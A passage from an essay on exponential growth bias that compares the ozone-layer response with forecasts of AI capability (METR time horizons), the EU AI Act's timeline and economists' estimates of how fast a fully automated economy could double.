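Levels of ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. According to WMO's summary, the 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The next assessment should update those dates. Its executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

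Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Cheating is another risk. After 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell more slowly than expected, and *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* attributes part of the slowdown to new emissions from eastern China, probably from new production.

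A recovery this slow is hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept more of the air cold. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

### Why governments succeeded

Few companies made CFCs, which made agreement and monitoring easier. A list in UNEP's files of producers reporting their output for 1980 has only 20 numbered entries, some with foreign subsidiaries. Negotiators did not have to change the habits of millions of farmers or drivers directly.

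Companies could also switch to other chemicals. Production of HFC-134a, a substitute that does not harm ozone, rose from 189 tonnes in 1990 to 132,000 tonnes in 2000. But hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are strong greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Without it, HFCs would have added 0.28 to 0.44 °C of warming by 2100.

The cost today looks modest. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply, about half of it unspent money from earlier years. That figure excludes what companies and consumers paid to replace CFCs, so it is weak evidence about the cost of the original phase-out.

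The most popular explanation is the ozone hole itself. Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, argues that people needed a disaster, not just good science, before they would act. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* also credits the hole with the treaty's rapid adoption. The timing fits, and so do the production figures, which show that the effect of the 1974 warning was wearing off. Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by about a third between 1982 and 1987, and output of CFC-113, an industrial solvent, more than doubled between 1980 and 1987.

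But Brooks gives the science too little credit. The prediction led to national bans years before anyone reported a hole, and governments had agreed to the Vienna Convention two months before that report. When they adopted the Protocol, scientists had not yet firmly established that chlorine caused the hole. The hole probably led governments to adopt the Protocol sooner and helped them tighten it, but without the theory they would not have known which chemicals to ban.

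### If production had doubled every year

None of these advantages would have helped much if CFC production had doubled every year. The 1 percent ozone loss that Molina and Rowland calculated in 1975 was six doublings below the catastrophic level. If ozone loss is proportional to the amount of gas, it would have reached that level in about 2010 at the pre-1974 growth rate, ten years after the gases actually peaked. With yearly doubling, it would have done so in 1981, six years before governments adopted the Protocol.

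The slow drift of the gases into the stratosphere would have made this worse. If the drift took five years, then at the old growth rate the air near the ground would hold a little under twice the concentration in the stratosphere. With yearly doubling, it would hold 32 times as much. By the time anyone measured damage at 3 percent of the catastrophic level, enough gas to cause the catastrophe would already have been rising toward the stratosphere.

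Production could not have doubled every year until 1987, because it would have reached 6.7 billion tonnes a year, about twice the weight of the oil the world then produced. Doubling every year until 1981 is harder to rule out. Production would have reached about 104 million tonnes a year, and production of a new chemical can grow very fast for a while. Production of HFC-134a, for example, rose 140-fold from 1990 to 1993.

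A 13-year path to a treaty would be far too slow for a harm that doubles every year. Production stopped growing sooner, in 1975, within a year or so of the prediction. If production had been doubling every year and had stopped growing as quickly, it would have levelled off at roughly twice its 1974 level, and diplomats would still have had years to negotiate. The quick response was possible partly because people could easily give up CFC spray cans. They had no such choice about CFC-113, which factories used to clean electronic parts.

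## Forecasts of AI progress and the pace of AI law

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely mostly on trend lines, several of them exponential, and have no equivalent of the chemical theory that Molina and Rowland used to estimate how much damage to expect. These forecasters know what exponential growth is and can see the data, and many have put their forecasts on record, so their errors help show whether exponential growth bias persists in informed people.

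### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known of these trends. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled contractors do most of the tasks against the clock, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

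ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and b is how steeply that chance falls with each doubling of t. The 50 percent horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the model works on it, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

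When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months (196 days) since 2019. After adding more long tasks to the test, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. By October 2026 its estimate was 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of handling the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. Of the 228 tasks in the January test, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

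Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so models can pass quickly through that range. This could have exaggerated the growth after 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was three and a half minutes. But growth stayed fast beyond that range. The horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, doubling every 97 days. Even the low end of METR's interval for the later model, 5.3 hours, gives a doubling time of 144 days.

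### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

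The table shows forecasts from Todd's article. Several come from LEAP, a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters who answer questions about AI every month. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
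| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average forecast | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
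| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Some forecasts of AI were accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Epoch AI, a research group, scored forecasts for 2025 and found most of the medians close to the outcome. For example, forecasters expected a best score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. Their only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

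Some people expected faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours.

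In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared public reactions to AI with those to COVID-19. He recalled that in early 2020, politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility when anyone extrapolating the case numbers could see it coming. He thought people were repeating the mistake when they concluded from AI models' remaining errors that the models would never do the work well. Extending METR's trend, he predicted that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Measured by the 50 percent horizon, they reached that point about four months early.

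Schrittwieser worked for Anthropic, which benefits if people expect rapid progress, but his forecast was still better than most. The comparison with COVID-19 is weaker on the cause of growth. An epidemic doubles because each patient infects others, and it keeps doubling until people change their behaviour or run out of susceptible contacts. The growth in the time horizon has less simple causes. Companies kept spending more on computing power and researchers kept finding better methods, and neither has to continue at the same rate.

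### A faster trend, not bad arithmetic

Exponential growth bias is the error of knowing a trend and still projecting it too low. A forecaster can also project a trend correctly but be wrong because the growth rate changes, as the biologists in Nice were when they expected the seaweed to keep growing sixfold a year. Even an accurate forecast can mislead if the quantity it predicts is not the one that matters.

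Todd admits to something like the bias. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. He had been inclined to expect a score of 10 to rise only to 12. He also says his forecasts were low because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, although it turned out too low.

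Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, got the arithmetic right, but her forecast was still far too low. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours.

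Her forecast depended almost entirely on the doubling time. If the starting point is 5.3 hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives 22 hours at the end of 2026. A doubling time of 129 days gives 46 hours, and 89 days, METR's January estimate for growth since 2024, gives about 120. British advisers made the same kind of mistake in March 2020, when they assumed that COVID-19 cases doubled every five days instead of every three.

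An older analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, is also evidence against the bias. It found that people in a forecasting tournament with prize money had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power. Computing power is one of the clearest cases of exponential growth in the field, so biased forecasters should have underestimated it. The researchers who expected a famous maths problem to remain unsolved until about 2054 probably weren't extrapolating a curve. Todd, who gave it a 7 percent chance of being solved by the end of 2027, says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

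Informed forecasters also make much smaller errors than the people in Wagenaar's experiments did. Todd forecast an 80 percent horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, and in October that seemed on track. If he is right, the usual forecast of three hours was one doubling too low. By comparison, someone with a β of 0.2 underestimates the pollution index by almost six doublings, though over a longer stretch of growth.

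LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups expected a larger impact from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. They could still overcorrect, because the trend could slow. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential flattens eventually, but knowing this isn't enough to predict when. METR has seen no slowdown, and points out that when only the early part of an S-shaped curve is visible, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it will level off.

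### What models do in real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks forecasters have been tracking the wrong quantity. He compares extrapolated time horizons with new data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. METR can't measure the newest models reliably, so forecasters estimate their horizons from an index of other test results. This method gives the best model of September 2026 an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam finds that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 177 times the horizon in Google's. By those ratios, the models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

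He thinks this is because test designers need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real work. Much of METR's evidence supports him. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software but two minutes on making coffee in a real kitchen. METR also says it mostly designs tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which favours the kind of work where progress is fastest.

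*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But within a year, the newest models had gone from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to borderline above it.

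If performance on real work trails performance on the tests by a constant factor, the forecasts are off by a fixed delay. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or two and a half years at 129 days each. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, adding two and a half years to the forecasts would not be enough.

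Four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, though, and the 80 percent threshold makes the gap look especially large. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Their 50 percent horizon is therefore probably around two hours, ten times their 80 percent horizon. Models that METR tested in 2026 had horizons of 16 hours or more at 50 percent and three to four hours at 80 percent, a ratio of only four or five. Agents evidently fail at real tasks more often for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length. Some of the tasks may be impossible, as Naam's critics have objected. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would have an 80 percent horizon of zero.

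Success on the longer tasks also rose quickly. The agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam has little data from Anthropic, whose progress METR examined separately. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most important evidence from the published report.

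Naam is right that nobody should treat a 26-hour horizon as a description of what AI does in an office. His evidence that AI improves much more slowly at real work is weaker. Settling the matter would take another year or so of company data, and if METR's trend holds, the horizon will double nearly three more times in that period.

### The EU AI Act, counted in doublings

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first broad law on AI, in April 2021. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026. The table counts the doublings of the time horizon since the proposal. One column uses METR's original doubling time of 196 days throughout, and the other switches to 129 days from the start of 2023. The counts for future dates hold only if the trend continues.

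| Date | Step | Years since proposal | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings with faster growth since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses apply | 3.8 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply | 4.3 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 | 9.8 | 13.3 |
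| August 2027 | General-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply | 6.3 | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, apply | 6.6 | 12.3 | 17.1 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices, apply | 7.3 | 13.6 | 19.0 |

The Montreal Protocol came 13.2 years after the first warning about CFCs, but at its earlier growth rate, production would have doubled only 2.3 times in that period. The EU needed less than half as long for its AI law, but AI's time horizon doubled ten to 13 times, growing about 900-fold at the slower rate and 10,000-fold at the faster one. A 16-hour horizon in August 2026 would correspond to roughly one minute in April 2021 at the slower rate and six seconds at the faster one.

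This is only a rough stand-in for a response lag, because the time horizon is not a harm, has no catastrophic level, and is not something the Act tries to stop growing. The starting date is also debatable, since the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Enforcement began 3.7 years after that release, or seven to ten doublings later. If Naam is right that ability in real work doubles only once a year, there were fewer than four doublings in that time.

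The rules for high-risk uses were also due to apply in August 2026. According to Cooley, a law firm, industry and member states objected that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Mondaq reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It delayed the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months, enough time for 2.5 to 3.8 doublings. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, according to National Law Review.

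Negotiations and missing standards took up the time, and none of this looks like exponential growth bias. METR did not publish its trend until the Act was already in force, so its drafters had no such curve to misjudge. The EU can be faster when a rule is narrow. The same amending regulation bans AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. That is 131 days after the regulation was published, or about one doubling at the faster rate.

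Fixed transition periods suit products that change slowly better than they suit AI models. Companies have until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into compliance with the EU AI Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. If METR's trend continues, the best models by then will have time horizons 13 to 50 times longer than the best models had in August 2025, and many of the older models will probably be out of use.

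## How fast an automated economy could double

American industry doubles its output only once every few decades. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) attributes this to the limited supply of workers. A firm that buys twice as many machines gains little if it can't find anyone to run the new ones. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An AI model that only writes software can't do physical work such as building factories or stringing power lines.

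Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asks what would happen if AI could do all the mental work that people do. He argues that such an AI could run machinery too, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, in nuclear plants and under the sea. Factories would then produce robot workers along with other goods. By his figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces someone paid $30 an hour earns back its cost in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of running day and night.

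### A two-industry economy

Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines, of which 80 make machines and 20 make steel. Each machine-maker builds one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel, and each steelmaker produces 40 tonnes a year. The 20 steelmakers therefore produce the 800 tonnes that the 80 machine-makers need. Ten machines wear out every year, so the economy gains 70.

If every machine needs a human operator and all the operators already have jobs, the extra 70 sit unused. If the machines run themselves, each one starts work as soon as it is finished, so the stock grows at a continuously compounded 70 percent a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or 0.99 years.

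Any other split is slower. With 90 machine-makers and 10 steelmakers, there is only enough steel for 40 new machines. With 60 and 40, the economy builds 60 machines and has 1,000 tonnes of steel left over. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best split, and the growth rate it allows, for any number of industries. If all output goes into growth, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

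Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. A gives the materials used up per unit of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment and buildings needed per unit of output. The maximum growth rate is the g at which every industry's output is positive and nothing is left over. In the example, the 80 new machines are 10 replacements plus 70 additions (0.7 × 100), and making them takes 800 tonnes of steel (80 × 10).

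If each machine needs a robot operator that takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as the machine itself, growth falls to 63 percent a year. If machines need no robot operators but each new one takes six months to install, the growth rate g satisfies g + 0.1 = 0.8 × e^(−g/2). That gives 52 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.3 years.

### The calculation for American industry

For the real economy, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with official tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel needs in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

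*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 technical series, keeps 398 of the industries and replaces their wages with the cost of robots and computing. It uses 2017 production methods and assumes no new technology. The table gives the doubling time in years, and each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above.

| Assumption added | Plants run as today | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
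|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing replace labour at their estimated cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel production need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment takes one month to come into use and buildings six | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, so his main estimate is a doubling time of roughly one year, before accounting for consumption. Data from 18 other industrial countries give similar results. In a simpler variant where people reinvest half of all output, the economy doubles every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. In the technical version, it is about a year and a half with solar power and four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that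 four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder's article suggests. In his tables, a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 when plants run day and night, yet he writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The computing cost is also very uncertain, because estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000.

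Input-output tables can also hide narrow bottlenecks, because they average over everything an industry makes. Some of Binder's readers suspected that factories for the most advanced chips would be too complex to double every year. He replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could build more chip factories early to make up for the long construction times. But he conceded that he had not examined this in detail and that a larger category could hide a bottleneck. This risk seems more serious than scarce minerals. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, and aluminium can often replace copper, the metal that worries him most. Oil would run short after a few doublings, which is one reason for the variant without fossil fuels.

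### Four years, then two

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. It makes a great many consumer goods and few of the machines that make machines. The two-industry economy can show what difference this makes. Suppose that only 20 of its 100 machines make machines, 5 make steel and the other 75 make consumer goods. It builds 20 machines a year and loses 10, which leaves 10 for expansion. If all the new ones go into making machines and steel, and consumption stays where it is, the number added after t years is

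(10 / 0.7) × (e^(0.7t) − 1).

The total doubles to 200 after 3.0 years, then reaches 400 after another 1.4 years and 800 after another 1.2. In the first year it grows by 14 percent. Someone who extrapolated that rate correctly, with no exponential growth bias, would expect the first doubling to take more than five years.

Binder finds the same pattern in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using a coarser table of 71 industries. He tracks electricity and other utilities, which take longest to expand because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. With plants running as they do today, their output doubles in 4.3 years, then again in 1.9 and again in 1.5. Running plants day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but adding half-year construction delays and a 50 percent savings rate brings it back to 4.3. If people save only 30 percent and construction delays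 last a year, the first doubling takes just under seven years.

These times are for the fastest possible path. The calculation assumes an economy where machines can already do everything, and a planner who knows where growth is heading and directs investment there from the first day. Real investors would hesitate and the first automated construction crews would make mistakes, which would slow the transition. But companies would probably have built many robots and power stations before automation was complete, which would shorten it.

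### A growth rate that itself doubles

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reached a similar doubling time by rougher methods. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and telling them what to do next. In the second, robots run the factories and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things almost as fast as physics allows.

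*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first stage would multiply physical output about tenfold, and a forum version of the paper expects this within a few years. The figure combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and a doubling from office staff moving to manual jobs. The tripling looks too high. It assumes AI could make the average firm as productive as the best, but Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between plants to things AI could supply, such as good management. The rest comes from prices, location and errors in the data.

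For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. One starts from the value that American manufacturers added in 2022, about 48 cents for every dollar of physical capital. At that rate, the capital takes about two years to produce its own worth. They then suggest that control by very capable AI could make the capital two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate down to a year or less. This last step is the weakest in the argument, and without it the estimate would remain about two years.

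The other method starts from a single robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and as well as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But robots that multiply this fast would need new factories within weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Then they halve it, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method. For the real world, rather than the hypothetical case, they settle on "a few years, rather than months or decades" in their appendix.

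The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks because their work was not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Binder's calculation is still better because it includes the mines, power stations and building firms that manufacturers depend on.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories turn out twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In other industries, costs have typically halved after one to five doublings of production. For the economy as a whole, the figure is about three doublings. The table shows what this would mean if the first doublings took a year each.

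| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time until a doubling takes 6.5 weeks | Total growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 8-fold |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 512-fold |
| 5 | 8.8 years | about 33,000-fold |

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that better machines add little speed once the economy's doubling time is no longer than the construction delay. In the two-industry economy with a six-month installation delay, doubling the machines' speed would raise growth from 52 to 91 percent a year, and doubling it again would raise growth to 145 percent. The growth rate would double each time only if the delays shrank as fast as the costs.

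Binder expects some acceleration even without new inventions. Today's methods save labour by using a lot of equipment, but an economy with cheap robots could use more labour and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers uses less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. It would also make sense to build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because after a few years the economy would be so much larger that the old machines would be only a tiny part of it. He estimates that with such changes the economy would double in four to eight months. He is fairly confident about removing offices and other things that only people need, and less confident about the rest.

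To estimate the final limit, Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which they take as evidence that complex self-copying machines could double in days or weeks. A podcast summary, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also refers to a case for weekly doubling. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made and only has to produce more rats, while an industrial economy also has to produce chips, steel and power lines. The supporting calculation extends the cost trend over a billionfold increase in the number of robots. With the fastest rate of learning, it gives a doubling time of less than a second, so it is of very little use for estimating the limit. The estimate of about a year is far more reliable than the estimate of weeks because it is based on existing factories.

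### Five things that would have to go right

Most economists expect much slower growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, because an ordinary textbook model produces it once capital can replace labour. They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast. But they argue that rapid growth would require five assumptions all to hold.

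They begin with fast automation across the whole economy. Binder thinks AI workers will spread like newly arrived skilled labourers, who can start in almost any firm. Binder also thinks a few years of delay would hardly matter when nobody knows whether such AI will come in 2030 or 2050. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with new workers. Their argument is stronger for now, since OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and a skilled labourer who failed that often would soon lose the job. But Binder is writing about AI that can do everything people can, which today's agents cannot.

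The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. If machines make goods almost free, people may spend most of their money on things that machines can't supply, such as land or a live singer. Some jobs may also stay with people because they are hard to define. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports on a book by three economists who argue that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest rather than the hardest.

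Binder replies that steel production doesn't depend on babysitters or singers. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. This requires displaced workers to learn the remaining tasks as quickly as the factories multiply, which seems optimistic when a doubling takes a year.

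Fast doubling also requires buyers for the output and firms that invest in producing it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline if automation takes away the wages of the people who buy the products. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that countries could buy weapons, since an arms race has no natural limit. Binder's own argument relies on competition between countries. If two start level, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years.

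Saving could well be the most important of these uncertainties. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which the economy grows at 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds to automation. In Binder's table, too, including consumption makes the doubling time roughly twice as long.

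Moll and Imas's fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the economy's value. In an economy that doubles every year, an attack that destroyed a tenth of all machinery would set growth back by about eight weeks. To stop growth, attackers would have to destroy half of everything every year. Fear of attacks could slow growth more than the damage itself if it made companies reluctant to let AI run their factories.

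In Binder's calculation, the economy doubles every year without any research, by building more of what already exists. This growth in physical output therefore doesn't need the last assumption they list, an explosion of new technology driven by AI that does research. It depends on the other four, mainly the first and third.

### Physical output and GDP

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Moll and Imas write about gross domestic product (GDP), which weights everything an economy produces by its price. Binder counts steel, machines and electricity, and deliberately does not convert them into GDP.

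The growth rates of GDP and physical output can quickly diverge. Suppose automated goods make up 20 percent of spending, and their output doubles in a year while everything else stays the same. GDP grows by about 20 percent. If their prices then fall until they make up only 5 percent of spending, the next doubling adds about 5 percent to GDP, although twice as many factories are running. The number of factories is therefore a better guide than GDP to physical harms such as pollution or waste heat.

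The economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", because new goods can break the link between measured wealth and how people behave. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives a two-good example in which even full automation need not produce rapid GDP growth. Physical output isn't a single quantity either while the mix of industries is changing, so Binder has to use electricity as a stand-in.

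According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published estimates of what AI will add to annual GDP growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. Some of the higher estimates don't require full automation. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, but exceeding 30 percent growth requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of them.

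Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. In their middle scenario, GDP is only 8 percent higher by 2030. Simulations by RAND, an American research institute, suggest that embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points.

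| Source | What grows | Under what conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Physical output | Full automation, after the mix of industries has adjusted | About 1 year |
| Binder | Electricity | Full automation, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then 2 |
| Forethought | Robots | Full automation with today's physical technology | About 1 year |
| Epoch AI | GDP | 30% of tasks automated, growth of 20% a year | 3.8 years |
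| Korinek and colleagues | GDP | Extreme scenario, growth of 15% a year | 5 years |
| Fernández-Villaverde | GDP | Growth of 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on saving | 6 or 32 years |
| Moll and Imas | GDP | Baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, growth of 4 to 5% a year | 14 to 18 years |

Moll and Imas suggest checking such figures by first asking people how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. Twice as rich means 4.7 percent a year, and ten times as rich means 16.6 percent. Moll and Imas expect most people to arrive at much lower rates this way.

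That is probably true, but exponential growth bias would have the same effect. Someone who believes in 15 percent growth but ignores compounding would expect to be 3.25 times as rich after 15 years, when the correct figure is 8.1 times. Growing 3.25-fold in 15 years takes only 8.2 percent a year. So the exercise can make a forecast more modest without making it more accurate. It still helps identify people who talk casually about 30 percent growth without noticing that it means a 51-fold increase in 15 years.

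### Eventual speed and timing

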